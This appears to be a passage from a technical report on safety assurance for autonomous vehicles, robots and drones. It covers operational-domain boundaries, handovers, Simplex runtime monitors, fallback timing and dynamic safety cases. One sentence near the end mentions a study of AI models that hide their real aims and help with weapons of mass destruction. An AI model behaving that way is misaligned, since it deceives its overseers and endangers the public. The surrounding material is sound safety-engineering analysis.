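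These measures do not guarantee independence, so engineers have to test the monitor in the conditions that cause the system to fail. In the fog example, engineers would find the monitor's weakness by testing it on 100 camera misses recorded in fog, but not by testing it on 10,000 recorded in clear air.

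## Crossing the boundary: handover and fallback

Detecting ice or a loose steering joint protects people only if the shuttle then responds safely. It can return to conditions it can handle, hand over to a person, switch to a simpler controller or stop. Each response takes time and can fail, so the safety case needs evidence about the response as well as the detector.

Hawkins, Alexander and colleagues (2026), in *Guidance on the Safety Assurance of Autonomous Systems in Complex Environments (SACE)*, devote one of the eight stages of their method to this problem. Engineers have to show that the system notices when it leaves its ODD, that it stays safe outside, and that it stays safe while it crosses the boundary. (The guidance comes from the University of York and uses the term ODM, for operational domain model.)

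### Four states and the moves between them

Hawkins and colleagues define four states by asking whether the system is operating autonomously and whether it is inside its ODD. The shuttle's ODD excludes ice, so the shuttle can drive itself on a wet road or on ice, and an attendant can drive it on either. There are twelve possible moves between these states:

| From | To | Assessment in the guidance |
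|---|---|---|
| Autonomous, inside | Autonomous, outside | Higher risk, should not last |
| Autonomous, inside | Not autonomous, inside or outside | Safe if the handover succeeds in time |
| Autonomous, outside | Autonomous, inside | Lowers the risk |
| Autonomous, outside | Not autonomous, inside or outside | Should be safe, ends the risky state |
| Not autonomous, inside or outside | Autonomous, inside | Normal |
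| Not autonomous, inside or outside | Autonomous, outside | Should never happen |
| Not autonomous, inside or outside | Not autonomous, on the other side of the boundary | Should be safe |

Engineers cannot rule out autonomous operation outside the ODD. A flash flood can cover a road without warning, or the system can detect the boundary too late. Sometimes nobody is available to take over, and continuing autonomously is then the safest option. But switching the automation on outside the ODD is always an error. If the attendant presses the start button on an icy road, the software should keep the automation off, but it can do so only if it has information about the ice.

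The guidance seems too optimistic about handovers that begin outside the ODD. It makes timeliness a condition of safety for handovers that begin inside the ODD, but not for those that begin outside. Timeliness matters even more outside, because it is harder for an attendant to take the wheel when the shuttle is already sliding than on a wet road beforehand.

### Recognising the boundary

One of the guidance's examples is an agricultural robot that can work in rain but not in snow. On a cold day, heavy rain turns to sleet and then to snow. Nobody has defined the point at which sleet becomes snow, so the robot cannot detect when it has left its ODD.

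Engineers often have to replace the real boundary with one that the system can measure. For example, a car whose ODD sets a maximum rain intensity uses the point at which its wipers switch to high speed as the limit. This works because the wipers speed up before the rain reaches the maximum. Similarly, a drone that can fly in winds of up to 15 km/h, with gusts of up to 20 km/h, might use a simpler limit of 12 km/h.

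Hawkins and colleagues ask engineers to examine four cases: approaching the boundary from inside, crossing it, approaching it from outside, and re-entering the ODD. In each case, the system can make errors of timeliness, accuracy and hysteresis. For the robot, these might be:

| Error | Example |
|---|---|
| Timeliness | The robot recognises the snow only once its wheels are slipping, or stops while it is still raining |
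| Accuracy | It mistakes blossom for snow, or mistakes snow that melts on a warm sensor for rain |
| Hysteresis | It starts work again in a short gap between snow showers, or stays parked for hours after the field has cleared |

It is dangerous for a robot to recognize too late that it is leaving its ODD, but recognizing this too early only reduces its working time. When the robot is returning, it is dangerous to conclude too early that it is back inside.

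### Rapid switching at the boundary

Near the boundary, a system can switch back and forth between "inside" and "outside", which the guidance calls flip-flopping. Suppose the robot stops whenever its thermometer shows less than 2 °C. The thermometer takes one reading a minute, with a random error of about 0.5 °C. If the true temperature stays at exactly 2 °C, about half the readings fall on each side, and the robot switches between stopped and moving about 30 times an hour.

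Hawkins and colleagues suggest two remedies. The system can treat itself as outside the ODD for a minimum period after each exit. A 30-minute minimum would limit the robot to two stops an hour. Engineers can also add hysteresis that favours early recognition. If the robot stops below 2 °C but starts again only above 4 °C, a random error would restart it about once in three weeks while the true temperature stays at 2 °C. But after a cold spell, the robot would stay parked in rain at 3 °C even though it could work safely.

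These remedies don't suit every system. The guidance also describes a ship that can navigate by itself only where the channel is wide enough. If the width varies, the ship may repeatedly hand control to the crew and take it back. It might keep control where the channel is too narrow, or give up control in a wide stretch when the crew is not ready. The ship can use its chart to plan ahead. Suppose it travels at 5 metres per second and the crew needs five minutes' notice to take over. A wide stretch of 2 kilometres lasts less than seven minutes, so the ship would have to ask for the next handover within two minutes of taking control, and the crew might as well keep steering. The ship could also choose a route with wider channels, as Hawkins and colleagues suggest.

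### A simple controller that takes over

Software can also take over from software. In the Simplex architecture, a high-performance controller that is not fully trusted runs the system in normal operation, and a monitor switches to a simple, checkable controller when necessary. According to *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models*, the simple controller does not need to do everything the other one does. The shuttle's backup, for example, would only have to bring the shuttle to a safe halt, not reach the hospital.

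Bloomfield and Rushby (2024), in *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective*, argue that very high confidence in a component requires both tests and a thorough understanding of how it works. They consider such an understanding of learned components infeasible at present, so they advise trusting the learned part as little as possible and guarding it with simpler parts that engineers can assure.

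If the shuttle starts to weave, it could switch to a backup steering controller that corrects less strongly. With a gain of 2 per second instead of 5, the backup would be stable up to a delay of 0.79 seconds instead of 0.31. By the loop equation, at a delay of 0.33 seconds it would shrink a swing to a tenth of its size in about 1.3 seconds. It also needs slower steering movements, which a worn motor can follow more easily. But the backup could only follow a lane that shifts sideways at up to 0.6 metres per second, instead of 1.5, so the shuttle would also have to slow down.

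Nesti, Salamini and colleagues (2025), in *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety*, tested the architecture on a real pendulum, which a motor keeps upright by moving an arm. The high-performance controller was a neural network with 128 hidden neurons, trained in simulation. The backup was a standard formula. The researchers first estimated the backup's region of attraction, the states from which it can bring the pole back upright. They approximated this region with an ellipsoid and defined an instability index that is 0 when the pole is upright and still, and 1 at the edge of the ellipsoid. The monitor then applied this rule:

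- If the index reaches 1, switch to the backup.
- Return to the neural network only when the index has fallen below 0.1.

The index grows with the square of the distance, so an index of 0.1 means the state is about a third of the way from the centre to the edge. The gap between 0.1 and 1 is another deliberate hysteresis, which prevents rapid switching. *Towards Safe Path Tracking Using the Simplex Architecture* (2025) uses a dwell time for the same purpose.

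When the researchers gave the pendulum a strong push, the network drove it towards instability. The monitor switched to the backup, which steadied the pole, and the network then resumed control.

A wrong command could in principle move the system, in a single step, from inside the region to a state from which the backup cannot recover, so the monitor should check the predicted next state as well as the present one. Nesti and colleagues left out this prediction because computing time was limited and their estimate of the region was cautious, and the problem never occurred in their experiments. They also varied the parameters of the simulated pendulum by 5% and found no state on the edge of the region from which the backup failed.

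The whole loop had to finish within 4 milliseconds, and the slowest of 10,000 measured cycles took 3.98. Those cycles cover only 40 seconds of operation, so they are weak evidence about rarer delays. The monitor also checks that new commands keep arriving from the network, so it can detect a missed deadline.

In a second test, a network steered a small rover along a corridor. The backup used only distances from a laser scanner. It limited the rover's speed as obstacles came closer and stopped the rover when one entered the innermost zone. A person then had to confirm before the network could resume. When someone threw a cardboard box in front of the rover, the backup ordered a stop within 100 milliseconds.

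The researchers also doubled the network's speed commands to imitate an attack. The rover began to weave, probably because the network had never driven that fast in training. The backup capped the rover's speed, and the rover reached the end of the corridor. But the researchers had kept the side zones small to avoid unnecessary stops, partly because the network normally never drives faster than 1 metre per second. The attack made that assumption false, so one successful run is little evidence that the side zones are large enough at higher speeds.

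### Acting while recovery is still possible

The monitor has to act while the backup can still recover the system. The shuttle's backup is full braking. Its cameras detect a person at 20 metres, and on a dry road at 25 km/h it needs 7 metres to stop, so the command to brake can come up to 1.9 seconds after detection. If the command comes an eighth of a second after that limit, the shuttle hits the person at about 12 km/h. If it comes half a second after the limit, the shuttle hits the person at full speed because the brakes have no time to act. On ice at 20 km/h, the command has to come within about 0.27 seconds of detection.

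In *Recoverability, Not Invariance*, Berrueta, Ibrahim and colleagues (2026) calculate this latest moment for more complicated systems. They prove that a trusted recovery mode brings the vehicle back from anywhere inside a "tube" around a reference path. The main controller, which may be learned, can do anything its actuators allow, as long as the monitor switches to the recovery mode while the vehicle is still inside the tube. The latest certified switching time is when the vehicle would leave the tube. After that it might still recover, but nobody has proved that it will.

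They tested this in 20 simulated flights of a drone around an obstacle of uncertain size. The main controller, which was not learned, planned for a radius of 0.30 metres, although the true radius ranged from 0.66 to 0.80 metres. The recovery mode allowed for the full 0.80 metres. All 20 flights reached the goal safely. In seven of them, the drone reached the edge of the tube before its planned switching time and switched successfully there.

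Another method that continuously blends the same two controllers' commands was also safe in all 20 flights, but averaged 6.7 seconds instead of 5.2. A conventional safety filter that assumed the 0.30-metre radius collided every time. The provably safe recovery mode thus protected the drone from an error in the main controller's plan, but only because the recovery mode had the right size limit. Berrueta and colleagues also used the method on a full-size racing car in the rain, where it repeatedly recovered the car from an aggressive line at the limits of its grip.

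### Choosing a fallback that fits the moment

A single backup may not suit every stage of a failure. *Continue, Abort, or Fall* (Ju, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes two backup policies trained for a humanoid robot that had learned to do flips, which last only one or two seconds. One policy abandons the flip and tries to land on the robot's feet, and the other falls in a way that protects the head and hands. Learned predictors estimate, 50 times a second, whether the flip or the feet-first landing can still succeed. The robot continues the flip if it can, otherwise tries to land, and falls protectively as a last resort. It can't return to an earlier option during the same flip.

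With strong random disturbances in simulation, the results were:

| Response when the flip is failing | Falls | Head hits the ground |
|---|---|---|
| None | 37.9% | 27.7% |
| Feet-first landing only | 7.4% | 5.0% |
| Protective fall only | 40.4% | 2.0% |
| Both, chosen by the predictors | 26.1% | 1.6% |

The landing policy alone led to the fewest falls, but those falls were the most damaging. The best choice depends on whether a robot's owner would rather prevent falls or head damage. The share of completed flips dropped from 62.1% to 59.6%, because the predictors stopped some flips that would have succeeded.

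The predictors gave 0.42 seconds of warning on average. A more sensitive setting would warn earlier but interrupt more successful flips, so Ju and colleagues chose one that raised false alarms in at most 1% of stable runs. On a real robot, the chosen policy succeeded in 15 of 18 trials. With so few trials, the true success rate could be from about 59% to 96%. The backups are also learned, so the evidence for them comes from tests, not proofs.

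Falling back too readily can also keep a system from finishing its task. *Backup-Based Safety Filters* (2026) describes a simulated robot in a narrow hallway with a side pocket, where a faster obstacle kept coming through. With two of the three methods tested, the robot retreated into the pocket whenever the obstacle approached, so it stayed safe but never reached its goal. With the third method, the robot used its normal controller 87.5% of the time and reached the goal.

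Stopping is not always the best fallback. *Runtime Safety Filtering for Two-Terminal Hazards in Robotic Battery Recycling* (2026) compared four fallbacks for a learned robot policy. Stopping the robot harmed task performance the most. Retreating cut the hazard rate from 0.269 to about 0.07. The other two methods, which changed the robot's commands as little as possible, left the hazard rate clearly higher than retreating did.

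### Guards that have to see

The pendulum's monitor needs only two angle sensors, but a monitor for a car in traffic has to know where the other road users are. Bloomfield and Rushby point out that such a monitor often needs machine learning to perceive its surroundings. They propose layers of monitors, in which simpler or different systems check the learned ones, down to parts that engineers can assure conventionally.

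Waymo's *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* describes an independent validation layer on board each car that checks every path the driving system proposes against physical limits and traffic laws. The layer acts as a backstop if a path breaks a limit or risks a collision. It is itself based on AI, including reinforcement learning, so it is not a simple, checkable controller of the Simplex kind.

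The company gives no figures there for how often the layer intervenes or how many dangerous paths it misses. It also does not explain what the car does after a rejection, or whether the layer relies on the same perception as the driving system and so shares its blind spots. An outside assessor could therefore give the layer little credit on the published information alone.

### The time budget

Whatever the fallback, it has to take effect before harm occurs:

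detection time + decision time + response time < time to harm.

The cumulative-sum monitor took 11 seconds on average to detect a loose steering joint. Hawkins and colleagues cite about 35 seconds for a driver to steady the steering after taking over from an autonomous car. These add up to 46 seconds, in which a car at 30 metres per second (108 km/h) travels about 1.4 kilometres, even if the decision takes no time. Here are some alternatives with the same monitor and speed:

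| Response | Time after detection | Distance travelled since the fault |
|---|---|---|
| Driver makes a first deliberate movement (average) | 2.7 s | 410 m |
| Car brakes gently to a halt by itself | 10.5 s | 500 m |
| Driver has steadied the steering | 35 s | 1,380 m |

Detection alone takes 330 metres. That may be acceptable for a loose joint if the car still keeps its lane, but not for a sudden patch of ice. For ice, the car needs a faster detector or must already be driving slowly enough.

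The 2.7-second figure comes from Liang, Calvert and van Lint (2025), *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions*, a review of 100 articles. One of the analyses it covers compares 520 takeover cases, whose average times ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds. These times are measured until the driver first deliberately turns the wheel or presses the brake, while the 35 seconds are measured until the driver has the steering under control. A safety case that relies on the shorter figure therefore has evidence only that the driver has started to act. *Driver Takeovers and Longitudinal Responses Analysis from Naturalistic Driving* (2026) notes that safety depends on how well the driver understands the situation as well as on takeover time.

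Averages also hide slow drivers. Suppose a car at 30 metres per second detects a stationary lorry 200 metres ahead and immediately asks the driver to take over. Full braking on dry asphalt takes about 65 metres, so the driver has to brake within 4.5 seconds, which an average of 2.7 seconds seems to allow. But in one experiment that Liang and colleagues cite, older drivers who had been reading took 4.3 seconds on average, with a standard deviation of 1.8. If their times follow a lognormal distribution, which has a long tail of slow responses, nearly 40% of them would brake too late. Those drivers were not in an emergency. People tend to react faster in one, so the real share may be lower.

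More notice helps drivers only up to a point. The studies in the review recommend between 5 and 15 seconds, and two of them found that the commonly used 7 seconds may be too short. With much longer notice, drivers may take the request for a false alarm and ignore it. Liang and colleagues therefore propose predicting how long each driver will need and adding a buffer, which averaged 6 seconds in the studies they compared.

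### When a safety case can rely on a person

A safety case can rely on human takeover if the system can keep the vehicle safe until even a slow driver is in control, and can still reach a safe state if nobody responds. This is possible at a planned boundary. If the car's map shows that the motorway ends in 3 kilometres, a car travelling at 30 metres per second has 100 seconds before it gets there. It can request a takeover at once, allow 35 seconds for the driver to take over and steady the steering, and still have 65 seconds to pull over if the driver does not react.

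The claim fails for the stationary lorry, because the car has to brake by itself and the driver can at most improve the outcome. It also fails for the humanoid's flip, because no person can respond within 0.42 seconds.

Long notice doesn't solve every problem. Hawkins and colleagues point out that people are poor at monitoring a system that rarely needs them. People also lose their driving skills without practice, but handovers tend to come in difficult situations that need more skill than usual. Evidence from alert volunteers who had driven themselves that morning may therefore overestimate how well people who have not driven for months would take over.

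### Confusion over who is in control

A handover can also fail because the person's belief about who is driving doesn't match the system's mode. Suppose the attendant leans on the shuttle's steering wheel. The software registers this as a takeover and stops steering, but the attendant believes it is still steering. If the shuttle is pointing 3 degrees away from its lane, it drifts a metre to the side in less than 3 seconds. In the opposite error, both steer at once, so the software steers back towards the centre of the lane when the attendant steers around a pothole.

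Hawkins and colleagues warn that even a clear takeover can make things worse if the operator misunderstands what the system is doing and overrides a safe action. *Driver Takeovers and Longitudinal Responses Analysis from Naturalistic Driving* reports that many drivers using driver assistance systems take over without a request from the car, so a safety case that analyses only requested handovers misses these takeovers.

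Rapid switching makes confusion more likely. *Left shifting analysis of Human-Autonomous Team interactions to analyse risks of autonomy* (Larwood, Sutton and Cockburn, 2025) describes a hypothetical assistant that recommends landing sequences to air traffic controllers. If tiny changes in the data keep changing its recommendation, or the recommendation takes too long to understand, a busy controller may start to ignore it or follow it without understanding it. The paper suggests hysteresis for simple cases, such as a light that turns green above 50%, but notes that this may not always be possible.

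Engineers can reduce the confusion by letting the system keep control until the person has clearly accepted it, for example by holding the wheel and pressing a button. The system then has to show who is in charge and start its own fallback if the person doesn't accept. The confirmation step adds to the response time, so a person should still be able to stop the vehicle by braking hard, without confirming first.

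### Fallbacks that many vehicles use at once

A fallback that is safe for one vehicle can be harmful when a whole fleet uses it, as the stopped cars in San Francisco's blackout showed. The York guidance focuses on one system at a time and doesn't explicitly address several working together.

Suppose a city has 500 shuttles, and each one pulls over for 15 minutes about once every 100 hours. If they do so independently, one or two are parked at any time on average. If snow starts to fall, all 500 leave their ODD together. If there are only 60 safe places to pull over, the other 440 shuttles stop in traffic lanes, where they block snowploughs and ambulances.

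The operator can set a separate time budget for the fleet. If the depots can take in 100 shuttles an hour, the recall has to begin five hours before the snow, so the operator needs a weather forecast and a rule that triggers the recall. If snow comes unforecast, driving home slowly may be a better fallback than stopping. At 20 km/h on ice, a shuttle can only just stop for a pedestrian, so the operator would need tests on ice before relying on this.

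## Keeping a safety case valid after a transition

Once a shuttle has stopped on ice, someone has to decide when its safety case applies again. That is easier if the case specifies the conditions it covers. Suppose it includes the claim that the shuttle can stop for a pedestrian as long as the friction coefficient is above 0.15. If ice lowers friction below that limit, the claim is still true but doesn't cover the road, so the operator suspends the service until friction is back above the limit. But if the shuttle weaves at a steering delay listed as safe in the case, that claim is false, and engineers have to withdraw it, revise it and find new evidence before anyone relies on it again.

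### From a fixed document to a dynamic safety case

Engineers have traditionally finished a safety case before a system enters service and then changed it as little as possible. *Dynamic Assurance Cases* (Denney, Menzies and Pai, 2023), a talk on work at NASA's Ames Research Center, summarizes the traditional view that an argument that needs an update after operation was invalid to begin with.

Denney, Pai and Habli (2015), in *Dynamic Safety Cases for Through-Life Safety Assurance*, proposed an alternative, the dynamic safety case, which stays connected to data from operation. Habli, in *Dynamic Reasoning for Safety Assurance*, describes its cycle of four steps:

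1. Identify the uncertainties in the case and the quantities that would reveal a problem.
2. Monitor those quantities.
3. Analyse whether any has crossed its threshold, and update the confidence in the claims that depend on it.
4. Respond by changing the system, the case or both.

Software can carry out some of the responses. In one of Habli's examples, the case assumes that traffic density stays below a certain level. If the density exceeds it, the software removes the branch of the argument that relied on the assumption. In another, when confidence in part of the argument falls below a threshold, the software creates an urgent task for an engineer to inspect the evidence. When the software removes a branch, it must also mark the claim above it as unsupported, because the remaining argument may otherwise look complete.

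These rules show which part of an argument has failed, but not how much more dangerous the system has become. To measure that, Denney and Pai (2024), in *Reconciling Safety Measurement and Dynamic Assurance*, use a risk ratio, which divides the current estimated probability of an accident by the probability in the approved case. They are concerned with practical drift, in which operators gradually relax protections to improve performance, and nobody notices the safety margin shrinking because no accident follows.

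Their example is an aircraft that taxis by itself, using a neural network to estimate its position from camera images. One protection switches the network off when it goes wrong. To clear the runway faster, the operators let this protection act later than the safety case specifies, and it then fails in 4 of 10 taxi operations:

| Estimate | Approved case | After the 10 operations |
|---|---|---|
| The protection works when needed | 75% (24 of 32 tests) | 71% (30 of 42) |
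| Runway markings are hidden | 5% | 6.7% |
| The aircraft runs off the side of the runway | 1.6 in 100,000 | 2.4 in 100,000 |

The risk ratio is about 1.5, but the accident stays in the same category of the risk matrix. If the operators also delay emergency braking, the probability of an accident rises to about 24 in 100,000, or 15 times the approved level. Even then, there may have been no accident yet.

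The numbers, which Denney and Pai chose for illustration, also show two weaknesses. First, the protection worked in only 60% of operations after the change, but pooling those operations with the old tests gives 71%. Second, the example's indicator tolerates 2 failures in 10 operations, but a protection that works exactly as well as it did in testing would exceed that limit 47% of the time.

Herd, Heinemann and colleagues (2026), in *A Subjective Logic-based method for runtime confidence updates in safety arguments*, propose a way to lower confidence faster after failures. In their example, a neural network found 2,334 of 2,440 traffic cones in tests, or 95.7%. Adding ten straight failures to that count would lower it only to 95.3%. Their method instead divides confidence in a claim into belief, disbelief and uncertainty. After every ten camera frames, it adds the new evidence, then moves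 some belief to disbelief if the network missed at least half of the nearby cones in any frame. In simulation, confidence dropped promptly after such misses and recovered slowly. The simulator supplied every cone's true position, but a car on a real road would need another way to detect its misses.

Burton, Zou and Shahbeigi Roudposhti (2025), in *Effective and reflective assurance for AI-based autonomy*, analyse why arguments about AI-based systems are less certain than those about conventional ones. They identify extensions to the usual methods, but claim only that combining these extensions may partly reduce this gap in certainty.

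There is little practical experience with these methods. Denney and Pai have a prototype tool that imports live data and shows in green or red whether each indicator is within its threshold. The company Edge Case Research has offered a commercial product for "live safety cases", described in Cârlan's *Build, monitor, and measure your live safety case in nLoop* (2023). *A vision for the dynamic safety assurance of ML-enabled autonomous driving systems* (Belle, Hemmati and Lethbridge, 2023) proposes software that would make a car pull over when the assurance level falls too low, but the proposal has not been tried. *Towards Dynamic Safety Cases for Cobots*, which applies the idea to robots that work beside people, reports that practical applications are scarce.

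Developers of the most capable AI models face the same problem because their systems also change after approval. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) finds significant limitations in safety cases from the AI alignment community, which studies how to make AI systems pursue the intended goals. Its own case study covers models that hide their real aims and help with weapons of mass destruction, and it builds on theoretical sketches.

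### A delivery drone

An invented example shows what a case with stated limits could look like. A supermarket delivers parcels by drone to gardens in a suburb. Its safety case claims that a drone with a parcel of up to one kilogram stays within 2 metres of its planned path and never lands within 5 metres of a person. The claim rests on these conditions:

| Condition | Limit in the case | Nearest known threshold | Indicator |
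|---|---|---|---|
| Wind | 10 m/s | The drone leaves its path at 14 m/s | Wind speed, averaged over 10 seconds |
| Motor delay | 60 milliseconds | Wobbling starts at 100 and stops only below 75 | Delay measured on every flight |
| Light for the learned person detector | 400 lux | Misses rise steeply below 200 lux | Light level, and people whom only the heat camera detects |
| Help from remote staff | Answer within 30 seconds | After 90 seconds of hovering, the battery is too low to return | Longest current wait |
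| Software | The tested version | Any other version | Version number at take-off |

The limits leave a margin. The motor limit, like the limit on the shuttle's steering delay, is below the lower of the two thresholds. The margin for remote help is 60 seconds, enough for a drone to stop waiting and fly home.

The case also states what happens after a breach:

| Breach | Action | Who can order it | Evidence needed to resume |
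|---|---|---|---|
| Wind above the limit | Land at the nearest safe site | Drone or duty operator | Wind below 8 m/s for 15 minutes |
| Motor delay above the limit | Land and stay grounded | Drone, technician or duty operator | Cause found and repaired, then test flights with deliberate pushes |
| Light below the limit | Stop deliveries and fly home | Drone or duty operator | Light above 500 lux for 15 minutes |
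| Detector misses a person | Stop all garden landings | Duty operator | Cause found, then 3,000 detections in similar conditions without a miss |
| Wait above the limit | Stop all take-offs | Dispatch software or duty operator | Queue empty, cause of the surge known, enough staff for another one |
| Wrong software version | Block take-off | Drone | Approved version restored, or a revised case for the new one |
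| Collision or uncontrolled landing | Ground the fleet and withdraw the case | Any employee or the regulator | Investigation, revised case and independent review |

By the rule of three, the 3,000 detections support a miss rate below 1 in 1,000, but only if the people, light and backgrounds vary as they do in real gardens.

Anyone who can order a stop can do so without asking permission. Only the company's safety manager can end a stop, except for a pause for wind or light, and after a collision an independent reviewer also has to agree. The manager responsible for delivery times has no say in either decision.

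The last row of the table covers causes that nobody listed. Denney and colleagues give a rule for recognising them. If the known causes of an accident become no more frequent and the protections work as well as before, but the estimated accident probability still rises, the design analysis is incomplete. If that probability exceeds the approved target, they advise stopping operation. If it is still below the target, the operator can strengthen a protection or, in some cases, accept the added risk.

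Updates during a mission are separate from updates between missions. A drone can land within seconds because engineers chose that response in advance, while revising the safety case may take them weeks.

### Why resuming needs more evidence than the trigger's absence

If wind caused the transition, a drop in the wind is nearly enough to justify restarting. The cause is known and lies outside the drone, and the old tests apply again. The lower wind limit for restarting only prevents rapid switching.

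The motor is different because of hysteresis. A drone that has started to wobble keeps wobbling even if the delay falls back to 90 milliseconds. Landing ends the wobble but doesn't fix the worn motor, which may respond quickly while cool and slow down again on the next long flight.

An alarm also raises the probability of a hidden fault, and a quiet period lowers it only slowly. Suppose 1 drone in 100 has a loose motor mount, which causes a wobble alarm on 1 flight in 5. A drone with a secure mount has the same alarm on 1 flight in 500. After an alarm, the chance that the mount is loose is about 50%. If alarms on different flights are independent, one flight without an alarm lowers this to 45%, ten lower it to 10%, and it takes 21 to get back to 1%. A technician could check the mount in minutes, so finding the cause is usually better than waiting.

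Releasing a faulty drone is also a worse error than grounding a sound one, because a faulty drone may hit someone, while grounding a sound one only delays parcels. The company can reduce this risk by resuming in stages, first over an empty field, then on one route, and then across the suburb. Three hundred independent flights without a breach support a breach rate below 1 in 100. Some of the early flights should repeat the conditions in which the problem occurred, because even a thousand flights on calm days provide little evidence about a fault that appears in gusts.

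Herd and colleagues suggest acting only when a drop in confidence persists, to avoid unstable back-and-forth reactions. That suits decisions such as retraining a detector, but a wobbling drone should stop without delay and wait before restarting.

### What the rules require

UL 4600 is a standard, not a law, and its current edition is the third, which UL Standards & Engagement's *Autonomous Trucking Incorporated Into Third Edition of UL 4600* (2023) announced in March. The scope in UL's *Evaluation of Autonomous Products* (2023) includes infrastructure, services and support processes that affect a vehicle's safety, and it allows a team of vehicles to count as a single item. Remote assistants and their workload therefore belong in the safety case. The same text describes the standard's requirements as necessary but possibly not sufficient.

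The UN rules on automated driving had not yet entered into force in early December 2026. The UN's vehicle standards forum adopted two identical sets on 24 June, according to The Korea Herald's *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars*. One set falls under a 1958 agreement, which lets a vehicle approved in one member country be sold in the others without further checks. The other falls under a 1998 agreement, which has no mutual recognition and whose members include the United States, Canada and China.

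Reports differ on the starting date. WAM's *New global rules clear road for driverless vehicles* (2026) put it roughly a month after adoption, while the secretary of the responsible UN working party told AFP he expected January 2027. The later date fits the six-month objection period that followed the UN's notice of 30 July.

The rules require manufacturers to have an audited safety management system, monitor their vehicles continuously and record safety-relevant data. According to a session report on GlobalAutoRegs, a site that tracks vehicle regulations, the drafts rely more on the management system, the safety case and monitoring in service than on strict pass/fail tests. If a manufacturer's safety case is only that the vehicle is safe in "normal urban conditions", an authority has no clear point at which to demand a stop.

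The stoppages of 2025 and 2026 in California led to requests for stricter rules. Mayor Lurie wrote to the state and also appeared on 28 July 2026 with Congressman Kevin Mullin, who proposed federal standards to keep robotaxis from blocking emergency workers, driving through active crime scenes or backing up intersections (Pho, 2026, *Federal lawmaker steps in after S.F. Waymo fiascos*).

### Revision without rationalisation

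If engineers can revise a safety case whenever evidence contradicts it, no evidence can show that it is wrong. Suppose the drone's detector misses 2 people in 1,000 instead of the permitted 1. An engineer under pressure could raise the limit to 2 and find a reason to accept the new figure. Even if each revision allows only 10% more risk than the last, ten revisions allow 2.6 times the original risk. The inquiry into the loss of a British Nimrod military aircraft criticised a similar habit, a culture of "paper safety" at the expense of real safety, as quoted by Habli.

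Automated updates raise a separate worry because no person has to approve them. The rule that Herd and colleagues propose increases confidence after every window without a violation. If fog blinds both the detector and the monitor, confidence in the drone will rise while the drone gets more dangerous.

Supporters of dynamic cases reply that the meaning of a fixed case also changes, but nobody notices. Belle and colleagues warn that static cases may become obsolete and inaccurate after deployment. When the drone's motors wear out, the case still includes the claim that the drone keeps to its path, and nobody is assigned to check it. Some cases that need revision may have been invalid from the start, as the traditional view holds, but that view doesn't help the people under the flight path.

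The reply is convincing as an argument for revising cases, but not for letting whoever runs the system revise them freely. Several safeguards can prevent that:

- **Rules fixed in advance.** The company writes down the limits, the actions and the evidence for resuming before the first delivery. Changing any of them needs the same approval as the original case.
- **A fixed point of comparison.** Engineers compare the current risk with the approved level, as Denney and Pai's ratio does, and not with the previous version. The ten small revisions would then show up as a ratio of 2.6.
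- **A fixed definition of failure.** In the taxiing example, Denney and Pai insist that the count of failures keeps its original definition even after operators have relaxed the protection. Otherwise the change would erase the evidence against it.
- **Different rules for narrowing and widening.** The duty operator can lower the wind limit from 10 to 8 m/s at once, because the old tests cover the smaller range. Raising it to 12 needs new tests. Narrowing is not enough when the drone itself has changed, since the old tests may then be out of date everywhere.
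- **Automation that can only take confidence away.** Software can stop a drone, mark a claim as doubtful and create a task for an engineer. Only a person can restore the claim.

How the software combines claims also matters. Denney and colleagues colour each claim green, orange or red and describe two rules for colouring the claim above. Under the strict rule, a claim turns red if any claim below it is red. Under the permissive rule, a single green claim below keeps it from turning red. The drone's safety depends on all five conditions at once, so its case needs the strict rule.

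An engineer can sign an approval without inspecting the evidence, however, and will probably start doing so if the software creates fifty urgent tasks a week. Herd and colleagues recommend recording all decisions for audit. An auditor could use the record to check how often reviewers reject requests to resume and how long they spend on each one. A reviewer who has approved 200 requests in a row, at two minutes each, provides little protection.
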